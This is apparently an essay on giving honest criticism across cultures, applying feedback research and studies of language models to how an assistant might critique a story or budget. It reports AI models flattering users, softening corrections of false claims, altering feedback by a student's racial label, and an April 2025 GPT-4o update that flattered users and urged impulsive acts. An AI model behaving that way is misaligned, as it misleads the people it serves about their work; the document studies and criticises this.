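People can dislike criticism and still value it. On one of Meyer's courses, a Dutch manager named Willem asked the group for help with Asian clients. Maarten, who was also Dutch, told him in front of everyone that he was inflexible and socially ill at ease. Willem's ears turned red, and the American, British and Asian participants stared at their feet. That evening, Meyer found the two men laughing together over champagne. Willem told her he hadn't enjoyed hearing the feedback, but such honesty was a gift.

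Willem might have given opposite answers if asked during the session whether he liked the feedback and again at dinner whether he was glad of it. The two men also knew each other well, so their friendship could explain his reaction as easily as Dutch culture could.

In a more systematic study of reactions, *Chinese and Dutch interpretations of supervisory feedback*, Van De Vliert, Shi and colleagues (2004) had 433 Chinese and Dutch students respond to scenarios in which a supervisor gives feedback. The experiment combined three factors: the student's own orientation (collectivist or individualist), the view of performance the feedback took (collective or individual), and whether the feedback was positive or negative.

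Collectivist students tended to rate the feedback and their relationship with the supervisor more highly when the feedback was about collective performance, and individualist students when it was about individual performance. Students also found positive feedback more informative than equivalent negative feedback, felt better about it and reported more constructive intentions.

The preference for positive feedback is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that positive feedback works better, because the students were reading about an imaginary supervisor and had no work to improve. The finding about matching is more useful, because it suggests that cultural fit involves what the feedback is about as well as how blunt it is. For the proposal, an assistant could report the missing 6,000 and explain it as a problem either for the organisation applying for the money or for the person who drew up the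 budget.

### Praise that a student refused to believe

*Pushing too Little, Praising too Much?* (Hu, van Veen and Corda, 2016) describes a misunderstanding that was the opposite of what Meyer's scale would predict. Yanjuan Hu came from China to the Netherlands in 2010 to do a doctorate with Klaas van Veen. In China, her teachers had praised excellent work and criticised weak work strictly and clearly. Van Veen thought that calling a learner's work weak was discouraging and seldom useful, so he asked questions, gave examples or rewrote a paragraph to show how it could be better.

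At first, Hu was happy when a colleague called her work good. After some months, she began to suspect that he praised work that didn't deserve it yet. At other times, he made no comment when she thought she had done well. Eventually she believed his compliments only if he sounded surprised and gave reasons, or if other colleagues agreed. When she asked about his criteria, he replied, "If you perform poorly, we will tell you." She felt like a weak student, although he thought her work was good.

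Hu used praise to work out where she stood, while van Veen often used it to encourage her. The writers in the experiment by Benoît and colleagues had allowed for their critics' politeness, but Hu didn't know how much to allow for. Talking about the problem helped Hu and van Veen. With support from Corda, a colleague, they began to say what they expected and how they had understood each other's remarks. Van Veen also tried to state his criteria and checked how Hu thought she was doing.

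Although Hu sometimes found van Veen too soft, she also found him blunt and offensive at times, so their account does not show that the Dutch are indirect. It covers only one pair, who studied themselves and reconstructed their conversations from memory. Both were working in a second language. For about eight months, van Veen was also mistaken about what Hu had studied, which lowered his expectations of her. Hu and van Veen acknowledge that Dutch doctoral students have trouble with vague assessment too, so some of the trouble may have come from the doctoral programme and not from either culture.

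### Whether failure makes people try harder

Research on motivation bears more directly on what improves people's work. In *Divergent consequences of success and failure in Japan and North America*, Heine, Kitayama and colleagues (2001) found that North Americans who had failed at a task persisted less on a follow-up task than those who had succeeded, while Japanese participants who had failed persisted more. The researchers' explanation is that people with a "self-improving orientation" treat failure as a sign of where they need to make more effort.

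Heine and Raineri (2009) repeated one of these experiments in Chile for *Self-Improving Motivations and Collectivism*. Students took a test in which they had to find a word linking three others, such as "dream" for "sleep", "fantasy" and "day". Some got mostly easy items and others mostly very hard ones. They marked their own answers and compared their scores with a false chart of other students' scores, which convinced most of them that they had done well or badly.

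The experimenter then left the room, pretending that a computer had crashed. The students had a sheet with more word items on one side and a tracing puzzle on the other, and could do whatever they liked. From another room, the experimenter timed how long they worked on each task, up to a total of 20 minutes.

In the original experiment, Japanese students worked on the new word items for longer after failing than after succeeding, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The Americans worked on them for longer after succeeding, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The evidence for the American half of this well-known contrast was therefore weaker than a short summary would suggest.

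Chile was a useful test because it had ranked 33rd of 40 countries for individualism in Hofstede's survey, below Japan (22nd) and the United States (first). If collectivism makes people persist after failure, the effect should have been at least as strong in Chile as in Japan. But the 60 Chilean students included in the analysis spent about as long on the word items after failure (134 seconds on average) as after success (129 seconds).

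The difference appeared in the tracing puzzle, on which the Chilean students spent 539 seconds after success and 246 after failure. Heine and Raineri see this as closer to the Japanese pattern than the American one, because the students who had succeeded turned to something new. But this would be an odd kind of self-improvement, since on these figures failure made the Chileans work less overall, for an average of 380 seconds across the two tasks, compared with 668 after success.

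In *Is it Always Good to Provide Positive Feedback to Students?*, Shu and Lam tested performance as well as persistence in 109 students in Hong Kong. About half were Chinese, and the rest were mostly North Americans who had been there for around three months. The students searched a grid of symbols for a specific sequence. Shu and Lam then falsely told each student that they had done either better than 70 per cent of their fellow students or worse than 60 per cent, and gave them a second search with no time limit.

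| Students | False feedback | Seconds spent on second search | Sequences found (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Failure | 772 | 41.15 |
| Chinese | Success | 739 | 37.69 |
| Western | Failure | 646 | 38.52 |
| Western | Success | 782 | 41.79 |

The Chinese students found about 9 per cent more sequences after failure than after success, while the Western students found about 9 per cent more after success. The difference in persistence came mainly from the Western students, who gave up sooner after failing. The Chinese students spent only about half a minute longer after failure than after success.

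Shu and Lam's study is the strongest evidence in this group that the same feedback can affect people's results differently, because it assigned feedback at random and measured what people did. But the groups were small, and students who choose to spend a term abroad may be unusual. The Western students were also paid, while the Chinese students received course credit.

In a second experiment, Shu and Lam had 93 Chinese students read an article between two searches that recommended either pursuing success or avoiding failure. News of success motivated the students who had read about pursuing success, while news of failure motivated those who had read about avoiding it. A few minutes' reading had produced a contrast among Chinese students like the one between the Chinese and Western students. The response to failure therefore seems to depend partly on a person's aim at the time, and not only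 on culture. That aim may differ between an author who hopes to win a prize and one who is afraid of missing a deadline.

Students in these experiments received only a ranking, which showed whether they had done well or badly but not how to do better, so the results apply more directly to marks out of ten than to a comment explaining why a story's ending fails. *Learning from failure* (2024), which reports six experiments with 1,306 people, confirms that failure feedback can make people tune out and learn less, but also shows that brief instruction afterwards could prevent this. Those experiments did not compare cultures, but they give a reason to explain negative feedback everywhere, instead of relying on failure to motivate people of some nationalities.

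### Comforting students in Taiwan

Comforting words can also carry a verdict. Fwu and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of teacher feedback on students’ decisions*, studied this in Taiwan, where they expected Confucian ideas of duty to influence how teachers respond to failure. They distinguished three kinds of response to a student who does badly in a maths test:

| Kind of response | What the teacher suggests |
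|---|---|
| Comfort about ability | Not everyone has a talent for maths, and you have other strengths |
| Comfort about duty | A good attitude matters more than the result, and you could try studying differently |
| Advice about duty | You reap what you sow, so work harder |

In one experiment, 270 pupils aged about 16 imagined they had scored 65 out of 100 and then read one of these responses. Compared with pupils who read either of the other responses, those who read the one comforting them about their ability were more likely to think the teacher considered them bad at maths and to say they would move to another field.

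Two of the responses were kind but had different effects because they gave different reasons for the low score. An assistant could make the same mistake by consoling the story's author with "Plot isn't everyone's strength", which would sound gentle but turn a criticism of one ending into a judgment of the writer's ability.

An earlier American study had also found that comforting students about their ability discouraged them from continuing with maths. Fwu and colleagues therefore suggest that this effect may hold across cultures, while the responses about duty are specific to a Confucian setting. Their experiment can't establish the second point because it included no Western pupils. It also measured intentions, not marks, and the pupils came from two of the most selective schools in the Taipei area.

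Fwu and colleagues note that encouraging struggling students to keep trying can put them under great pressure, and that some might do better in another field.

They also asked 366 trainee teachers how they would respond to such a student. About 60 per cent tended to give all three responses, and the rest gave the two about duty. This may be because recent school reforms, inspired partly by the United States and Finland, have encouraged teachers to help pupils find their individual strengths. If so, these teachers were combining an older norm with a newer one, and a single label for Taiwanese feedback would describe neither group well.

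### From countries to individuals

Even a real difference between two national averages may say little about the next person from either country. In Zhu's survey, the difference in willingness was about 0.19 standard deviations. If the answers in each country follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a simple formula gives the chance that a random Chinese respondent is more willing than a random American one:

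P = Φ(d / √2)

Here, d is the difference in standard deviations and Φ converts it into a probability. The result is about 55 per cent, not much better than chance. The belief that feedback would help differed more, by about 0.56 standard deviations, but this still gives only 65 per cent. An assistant that guessed a user's attitude from their nationality would be wrong nearly half the time in comparisons like the first and about a third of the time in comparisons like the second.

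Batista warns against using national data on culture to draw conclusions about individuals, which is a form of what statisticians call the ecological fallacy. *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models* goes further, arguing that the national scores average together unrelated questions and so can't describe individuals or groups within a country. If that is right, it weakens the case for using Hofstede's rankings to explain why Hu and van Veen misunderstood each other, or to choose Chile as a test of collectivism, but it doesn't affect what the students in those experiments did.

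Meyer agrees that individuals vary a great deal and says people should not assume someone's traits from their nationality. She replies to critics that anyone who ignores culture will judge everybody by their own culture's habits. This is a fair point about assistants too, since an assistant that ignores culture still gives feedback in a particular style. Her argument is a good reason to expect misunderstandings, but it doesn't make a country's position on her scale a reliable guide to a particular author.

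Labels that cover several countries are less useful than national ones. The Netherlands and the United States are both "Western", but Meyer places them some distance apart on criticism. Cheynet and colleagues (2026) note that education also varies between Western countries. China, Japan and Taiwan differ from one another too, so the findings about persistence in Japan don't show how a Taiwanese teacher should comfort a pupil.

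Some of the evidence is also old. The experiments in Japan and North America appeared in 2001, and the Chinese and Dutch scenarios in 2004. China introduced a new school curriculum in 2001 that put more emphasis on individual development, and Taiwan has had its own reforms since. A 20-year-old in either place may have grown up with different feedback than the students in these studies did.

The experiments and surveys described here also cover few places, mainly the United States, the Netherlands, Chile and parts of East Asia. Students made up most of the samples, and many of them responded to imaginary situations. Fwu and colleagues cite an estimate that 96 per cent of the people studied in leading psychology journals came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which hold 12 per cent of the world's population.

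For much of Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, popular guides offer brief descriptions that are hard to check. For example, *How You Give Criticism Depends on Where You Live*, published by strategy+business, describes an infographic based on Meyer's work in which people in Ghana deliver criticism through mutual friends. That may be true of some Ghanaian workplaces, but it is little help to an assistant chatting with a Ghanaian novelist, because they have no mutual friend to pass on the criticism.

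## Choosing how direct to be with a particular user

An assistant has three ways to decide how bluntly to describe the story's ending. It could use one clear style with everyone. It could guess the author's culture from a name, language or nationality, and write in the style it associates with that culture. Or it could ask the author how direct to be, and follow any wishes the author has already stated. The verdict should stay the same in each case, though research on adaptation suggests that this is harder than one might expect.

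### One clear style for everyone

An assistant that criticises everyone's work in the same style treats users equally, and they can learn how to interpret it. Yanjuan Hu couldn't tell how far to discount her supervisor's praise, but someone who uses an assistant often will learn what "needs rewriting" means if it always means the same thing. Users are also less likely to miss criticism that is stated plainly.

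*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests how models correct people in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned questions from a multiple-choice exam benchmark into false statements and put them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some versions, the user asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student wanted search terms for an exam or a professor wanted academic papers, and the false statement was only part of the request. The student and the professor are like an author who hands over a budget without asking anyone to check the total.

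The researchers studied four kinds of phrase in the replies: explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise ("excellent and insightful") and confirmation ("validates your finding"). Gemini 3.5 Flash did most of the labelling. Its labels matched those of native speakers fairly well, though less well in Yoruba than in English.

The models pushed back in 65.3 per cent of their replies to the student and the professor, but typically fewer than half of those replies contained an explicit refutation. In 29.4 per cent of all replies, the models mixed pushback with affirmation, and most models tended to affirm first. They pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. Starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" could increase pushback, but it didn't always remove the flattery.

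Corrections were more indirect in Hindi and Yoruba than in the other languages. In those two languages and in Chinese, most replies that pushed back did so only indirectly. This fits the common description of the three languages' cultures as high-context, but the models may not have been following local manners. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi, although research on South Asian families describes praise there as relatively restrained. Models also tend to perform worse in languages with less training data, so some of the hedging may reflect uncertainty about the facts.

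To find out whether readers notice these corrections, the researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese online. They left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models' replies in those languages did not always sound natural. Each participant rated the accuracy of a false statement from 1 to 5, read a model's reply to a student who had repeated it, picked out useful search terms, and rated the statement again. They did this for five statements and saw only one of four kinds of reply throughout. The table shows which kinds reliably moved ratings towards the truth.

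| Kind of reply | English speakers | German speakers | Chinese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation without affirmation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indirect pushback without affirmation | No | No | No |
| Affirmation, then indirect pushback | No | No | Yes |
| Affirmation only | No | No | No |

English and German speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only about 29 per cent of the time after indirect pushback without affirmation. After explicit refutation, the plainest type of reply, the figure was 47 per cent for English speakers and 44 per cent for German speakers, so more than half of the ratings were still wrong or undecided.

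Length was probably part of the problem. Replies to requests like these averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any pushback. If an assistant mentions the missing 6,000 in the fortieth line, the proposal's author may never see it, however blunt the sentence is.

The Chinese result could mean that Chinese speakers accept a correction more readily when approval comes first, but the experiment can't separate culture from other explanations or rule out chance. Each language group saw a different set of false statements, and the Chinese speakers had more formal education on average. Each of the four conditions had only about 25 people per language, and their responses varied widely.

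It also tested corrections to factual claims that the participants had not written. People have less to defend when they read that a stranger is wrong about astronomy than when they read that their own ending fails. The result applies more closely to the budget, which has a sum to correct, than to the story.

The experiment also left out explicit corrections accompanied by a kind remark, the combination that would be most useful to an assistant. The researchers considered including it, but the models produced too few replies of this kind. So the results support stating the fault outright, at least for English and German speakers, but they don't show that adding kindness makes a correction less effective.

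Bluntness can also put people off. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, had 158 people imagine telling a chatbot about a questionable plan, such as eating a burger and fries or watering plants with a hosepipe. A direct chatbot replied with messages like "You should not use a hosepipe." A polite one suggested an alternative. The direct messages provoked more reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to restrict their freedom, and made them less inclined to follow the advice. But participants found the polite messages unsurprising, and some called them boring.

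These were orders about everyday choices, whereas the story's author has asked what is wrong. Some of the polite messages also gave a reason, such as saving carbon emissions, while the direct ones gave only the instruction, so the reason may have helped as much as the politeness did. An assistant can avoid much of the problem by being direct about the fault and less insistent about the remedy. For example, "The letter turns up by luck" describes the text without telling the author how to change it.

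### Whose manners a single style follows

One objection to using a single style for every user is that any style comes from a particular culture. Its designers may think it is clear when it only matches what counts as good manners where they live, and everyone else then has to adjust.

Work on taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, offers some evidence for this. When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 450 invented situations, only some of which called for taarof, and gave a selection of the situations to 33 people.

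| Who replied | Suitable replies where taarof was expected | Suitable replies where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| People with no Iranian background | 42% | 82% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60% | 87% |
| Native speakers of Persian | 82% | 91% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations where taarof applied. A developer who checked only for general politeness would have missed the problem. The models were GPT-4o and others of that period, so newer ones may do better.

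Compliments were among the hardest situations for the models, though none of the situations involved criticism of a draft. Under taarof, a person who receives a compliment should play it down. If an Iranian author answers praise for the dialogue with "It's nothing, really", an assistant might think the author has a low opinion of the dialogue and start to agree. The assistant can avoid this mistake without knowing about taarof by keeping to its verdict when the author offers no new information.

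Even people who share a language can take the same softening word differently. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people in Britain and 26 in the United States to interpret remarks such as "You've been very helpful", with and without modifiers like "very". "Quite" weakened a remark more for the British participants than for the Americans, by 0.28 standard deviations of each person's ratings. This difference appeared only with negative words such as "boring" and "difficult". The British participants also took "very" as stronger than the Americans did. The two groups did not differ reliably on "slightly", "kind of" or "extremely".

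In a second experiment, with 39 people, a narrator described each situation, so that nobody in it had a reason to be polite. The gap for "very" closed, but the gap for "quite" remained, which suggests that the word itself has a different meaning in the two countries. Machino and colleagues then fitted a version of the politeness model by Yoon and colleagues, in which a speaker weighs up each possible remark:

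value of a remark = a × information + b × kindness − cost of extra words

Listeners infer what a speaker probably meant from the remark. A model of this fit best when the meanings of the modifiers, the weights on the speaker's goals and the effort of speaking all differed between the countries. But setting the weight on kindness to zero barely changed the fit, and a simpler version in which only the meaning of "quite" differed did best on the measure that penalises complexity most. Machino and colleagues warn that usage also varies within each country, and their samples were small.

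If the finding about "quite" is right, an American author who is told that the story's opening is "quite slow" will take it as a worse fault than a British author would. The assistant can avoid this without finding out where the author lives. It can write that 450 of the 2,000 words pass before anyone speaks, which both authors will understand.

An assistant that uses a single style for everyone can reduce misunderstanding by relying on numbers, quotations and plain descriptions of the text, which vary less in meaning between cultures than words like "quite" do. But it can't avoid local customs entirely, because leaving out a greeting or an apology can seem rude in one place and efficient in another.

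### Guessing the user's culture

The case for adaptation is strongest when the writer already knows who the reader is. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five emails, written by an American employee to a supervisor, into Japanese using three different prompts. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated the results from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | How appropriate the tone was | Willingness to do as the email asked |
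|---|---|---|
| Translate the email | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Translate it for a Japanese supervisor, politely | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| The same, with an explanation of Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

The improvements were small, and most of the gain in appropriateness came from telling the model who the reader was. Only the prompt with the explanation of etiquette increased willingness to comply by a statistically significant amount.

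With more guidance, GPT-4.5 replaced first names with surnames and titles and strengthened apologies and thanks, but its directness hardly changed. It seems that a message can become more suitable for a Japanese reader without becoming much vaguer. This is limited evidence about criticism, though, because one of the emails disagreed with a timeline and none criticised the supervisor's work.

One change affected more than the tone. In the original request for an extension, the employee explains that a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The translation made with the etiquette prompt adds a reference to "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues treat this as a conventional way to soften a request, and a Japanese supervisor might well read it that way, but someone who took it literally would blame the employee for the delay. Similarly, if an assistant softens its criticism of a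 story by apologising for its own poor understanding, the author may conclude that the assistant misread the story and that nothing needs fixing.

Adaptation can go much further wrong when a model has only a label for the user. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They used each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student is White", and looked for words that became more or less common in the feedback.

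Feedback to students labelled as Black used "great", "powerful" and "perspective" more often than feedback to students labelled as White, and used "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. Feedback to students labelled as Hispanic used "English", "family" and "cultural" more often. GPT-4o advised one student labelled as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". When the label was "English language learner", the models focused on spelling and grammar and commented less on the argument.

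Tan and colleagues also measured what share of the feedback consisted of the 20 words most typical of each label. For the label "Black", the share rose from about 1.0 to 2.9 per cent. Names such as Lakisha or Juan, given without a label, had smaller and less consistent effects.

Word counts can't show exactly how many faults the models left out. The prompt also asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, so the models may have thought they were meant to use the label. The models were also older. But the essays were identical, so the students' work can't explain the changes. The models changed which points they reported and how they judged the writing, not only how they phrased their feedback. If an assistant did the same with the story, it might tell one author that the letter turns up by luck and instead tell another about the power of their cultural perspective.

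Some adapted replies also look right but rest on a stereotype. In one taarof scenario, a woman in an Iranian restaurant offers to pay the bill. GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying, but its stated reason was that men customarily pay. Taarof calls for insisting in that scenario whether a man or a woman makes the offer. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found several such replies, and people with no Iranian background made similar assumptions.

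Zhu's survey suggested that even an assistant with accurate information about every country would often misjudge the person it was talking to. The formula used there, Φ(d/√2), also applies to a preference for direct criticism if that preference follows a bell curve with the same spread in both countries.

An assistant talks to one user at a time and has to guess which style suits them. Suppose it is blunt with everyone from the more direct country and gentle with everyone from the other. If the blunt style suits people above the midpoint between the two countries' averages, and the gentle style suits people below it, the assistant will choose the right style with probability Φ(d/2).

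| Difference between the averages (d) | Chance that a random person from the more direct country prefers more directness | Chance that the assistant picks the right style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 66% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 84% |

At d = 0.5, which many psychologists would call a medium difference, the assistant would choose the wrong style for four users in ten, compared with five in ten if it tossed a coin.

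Large differences between countries are probably uncommon. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework of work-related values and found that about 80 per cent of the variation lay within countries. The share between countries ranged from 16.6 per cent for individualism to 20.8 per cent for attitudes to power. *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture* describes an earlier reanalysis of Hofstede's own data, in which country also explained little of the variation between individuals.

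If a fifth of the variation lies between countries, national averages are spread half as widely as the people within a country. Two random countries would then differ by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, which is close to the second row of the table, though some pairs would differ far more. These figures concern values such as individualism, and preferences about criticism may not follow exactly the same pattern.

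The language a user writes in is a more useful cue than nationality, partly because the user has chosen it. Models respond strongly to it. In the taarof tests, GPT-4o scored 33 points higher on situations that called for taarof when the prompts were in Persian instead of English, while removing the mention of Iran made little difference to the larger models. An assistant should follow the ordinary conventions of the language it is using, including its forms of address.

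People who speak the same language don't all share the same manners. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites research showing that "please" is routine in British English, while Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has power over the other. British students tend to defer to lecturers, whereas Australian students treat them more as equals. Among German speakers, directness in requests varies with age. A user who writes in English may have learned it as a third language and have none of these habits.

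### Following the user's wishes

An author who writes "Be blunt, I can take it" has told the assistant more about their preferences than their nationality could. Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend that users control any cultural adaptation, so that systems don't have to make assumptions based on demographics. Tenzer and colleagues suggest profiles that users can see and select, such as one for a Japanese workplace. Such a profile may still contain a stereotype, but the user can see that it is on and turn it off.

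Users can also mention culture themselves. If an author says they are Japanese and would like formal comments, the assistant can follow that request without guessing. The same applies if the proposal's author wants help with a note to a Japanese colleague, because the author knows the colleague and can correct the tone.

The weakness of this policy is that people don't always ask for what helps them. They tend to rate agreeable assistants highly, and even Willem, the Dutch manager who was grateful for harsh feedback, hadn't enjoyed hearing it. Some people who ask for brutal honesty are hoping to hear that their work has no serious problems. Asking questions also takes time, which matters if the proposal is due in ten minutes.

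The assistant should therefore let a user's stated wish change its wording but not its verdict. If the story's author asks for a brutal critique, the assistant can stop softening its criticism, but it shouldn't invent faults or call the dialogue weak. If the author wants to hear only what works, the assistant can praise the dialogue and add that it has left out some problems, including one that affects whether the story is ready to send. The author can then decide whether to hear about it. If the author asks whether the story is ready, the assistant should say that it isn't, though it can say so gently.

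Many users will express no preference, so the assistant needs a default. A reasonable one is to name the main fault in plain words near the start, explain why it matters, and be courteous about the remedy. The evidence for this default is better for English and German speakers than for anyone else, so it should be easy to change. After the criticism, the assistant could add, "I can be blunter or gentler if you'd like."

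The author's reply may also show whether the wording worked. If they write, "Great, I'll send it tonight", they have probably missed the point about the ending, and the assistant should repeat it more plainly. If they seem hurt, the assistant can change its tone but keep the criticism. Marcus Klopfer's British boss could have avoided trouble by checking what Klopfer had understood.

### Three wordings of the same criticism

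The main fault in each of the invented works could sound like this:

| Wording | Story | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "The ending doesn't work. The letter turns up by luck, so neither sister does anything to end the quarrel. Rewrite it before you submit the story." | "The budget is wrong. The items come to 46,000, but the total says 40,000. Find the error and correct it before you send this." |
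| Moderately softened | "I think the ending needs rewriting before you submit this. The letter turns up by luck, so the sisters never settle the quarrel themselves, and I'd expect that to disappoint the magazine's readers." | "The aim is clear, but the budget needs correcting before you send this. I make the items 46,000 and the total says 40,000, so the funder can't tell how much you need. Could you check which figure is wrong?" |
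| Indirect | "In the argument over the dog, the sisters drive everything. At the end, luck does it for them, when the letter turns up in a coat. I wonder whether readers would feel let down by that. It might be wise to hold the story back until one of the sisters brings the letter to light." | "A funder who added up the items would get 46,000, and might not know what to make of a total of 40,000. It could be safer to wait until the two agree before sending this, as the funder may otherwise be unsure how much you need." |

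The assistant can check a version by rereading it as though it hadn't seen the draft, and asking what is wrong, how much it matters and what the author should do. For the story, all three versions should lead to the same answers: luck ends the quarrel, this is serious enough to delay submission, and the ending has to change. For the proposal, the answers should be that the items and the total differ by 6,000, the funder can't tell how much the project needs, and the author has to correct the figures before sending it.

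The indirect versions pass by a smaller margin. In the indirect version for the story, only the advice to hold the story back shows how serious the fault is, and a literal reader might take "It might be wise" as introducing one option among several. In the direct versions, "Rewrite it" is an order, much like the messages that irritated people in the experiment by Cox and colleagues, and an author who thinks of a better solution may resent it. The moderately softened versions are a sensible default.

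In the moderately softened versions, the softening applies to the assistant's opinion ("I think") and to the request ("Could you check"). It doesn't apply to the fault. The letter still turns up by luck, not "slightly" by luck, and the total is still 40,000. Once the downgraders reach the fault itself, its meaning starts to disappear:

| Wording | What the author can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "The ending relies on luck, and I'd hold the story back until you've changed that." | What is wrong, how serious it is and what to do |
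| "The ending relies a little on luck, so you might look at it again if you have time." | What is wrong, but it now seems minor and the revision optional |
| "Some readers may have questions about the ending." | Where to look, but not what to look for |
| "The ending will certainly get people talking." | Nothing useful, and many authors would take it as a compliment |

Each line is only a little gentler than the one before, so an assistant that keeps softening its reply to be polite could reach the last one without noticing. It should compare each new version with its original verdict, not with the previous version.

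## Training a model to criticise honestly

An assistant can limit how much it softens criticism only if its training hasn't already made flattery its default reply. Developers can try to reduce flattery by giving the model instructions, training it further, or altering its internal activity while it writes. None of these methods fully solves the problem, partly because the signals that teach a model to be pleasant can also teach it to flatter.

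### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Preference training often uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's own replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these signals can measure whether a reply is correct and safe, whether it follows the developer's rules and whether users like it.

One common signal comes from a reward model, which learns to imitate human raters from their choices between pairs of replies. It usually assumes that

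P(raters prefer reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two replies. Suppose raters see two replies to the story's author. One explains that the ending depends on luck, and the other calls the ending moving. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the compliment, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.41 higher.

The next step can greatly enlarge this small difference. Training typically balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If it finds the best possible balance, the result is

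new odds of flattery = old odds × e^((reward for flattery − reward for honesty) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery rise about 58-fold, so a model that used to choose the compliment half the time would now choose it 98 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, and real training rarely reaches the best balance, but they illustrate how the 40 per cent of raters who preferred honesty could end up with almost no influence.

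Training can reward flattery even when raters don't enjoy it, because someone who has skimmed the story may not notice that a compliment is undeserved. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. An author who clicks thumbs-up also does so right after reading the reply, long before a magazine decides on the story, and a rejection never reaches the model.

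### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. This fits the account above, but OpenAI published no weights or measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings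 contributed.

OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Before the release, it had tested the update on a small number of users, looking at their ratings, which replies they preferred and how much they used the model. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such a test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when the metrics are good.

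OpenAI also gave a broader explanation. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, quotes its admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context", so one default personality could not suit them all. That is true of tone, but it doesn't explain this failure very well, because urging people to act on impulse isn't a matter of local manners, and a choice of personalities would not have fixed it.

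Users can now choose a style for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth. However, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list five changes to the default tone or style of its everyday models between January and May 2026. After an update, regular users who ask for criticism may have to relearn how serious a problem is when the assistant says a scene "could be tighter".

### What developers' written rules ask for

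OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company's models should behave, says the assistant should give constructive feedback on users' work and act as a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". It prohibits white lies and deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. OpenAI's notes on its December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to the passage on feedback, although the August update clarifies how to handle false premises.

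In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. The unacceptable reply praises the poem and doesn't mention that it departs from the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The acceptable reply mentions this only after a paragraph of praise and a suggestion about imagery. It adds that the departure is "perfectly fine" and finishes by calling the poem "unique and evocative". This is close to a feedback sandwich, and a model that learned from it might also put its criticism of the story's ending between two compliments. The harm is slight for a haiku, since many modern haiku ignore the syllable count.

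Under OpenAI's rules on style, an assistant should answer clearly and directly, as a colleague would, without sugar-coating or too much softening, but it should also be warm enough to leave users "energized, inspired, and maybe even smiling". These aims can conflict when it has to tell an author that the ending doesn't work. The ranking of the rules helps, because only an explicit instruction can override the rules against lying and sycophancy, whereas a user can change the default tone just by writing casually. This roughly matches the distinction between verdict and wording. It also leaves a gap, because a company that builds a writing app on OpenAI's models could explicitly instruct them to encourage everybody.

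Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on general principles. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* repeats its advice that Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and should engage critically with ideas instead of offering empty validation. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to placate someone. An assistant that placates an author by saying "The ending will certainly get people talking" breaks this rule, even if the sentence is true.

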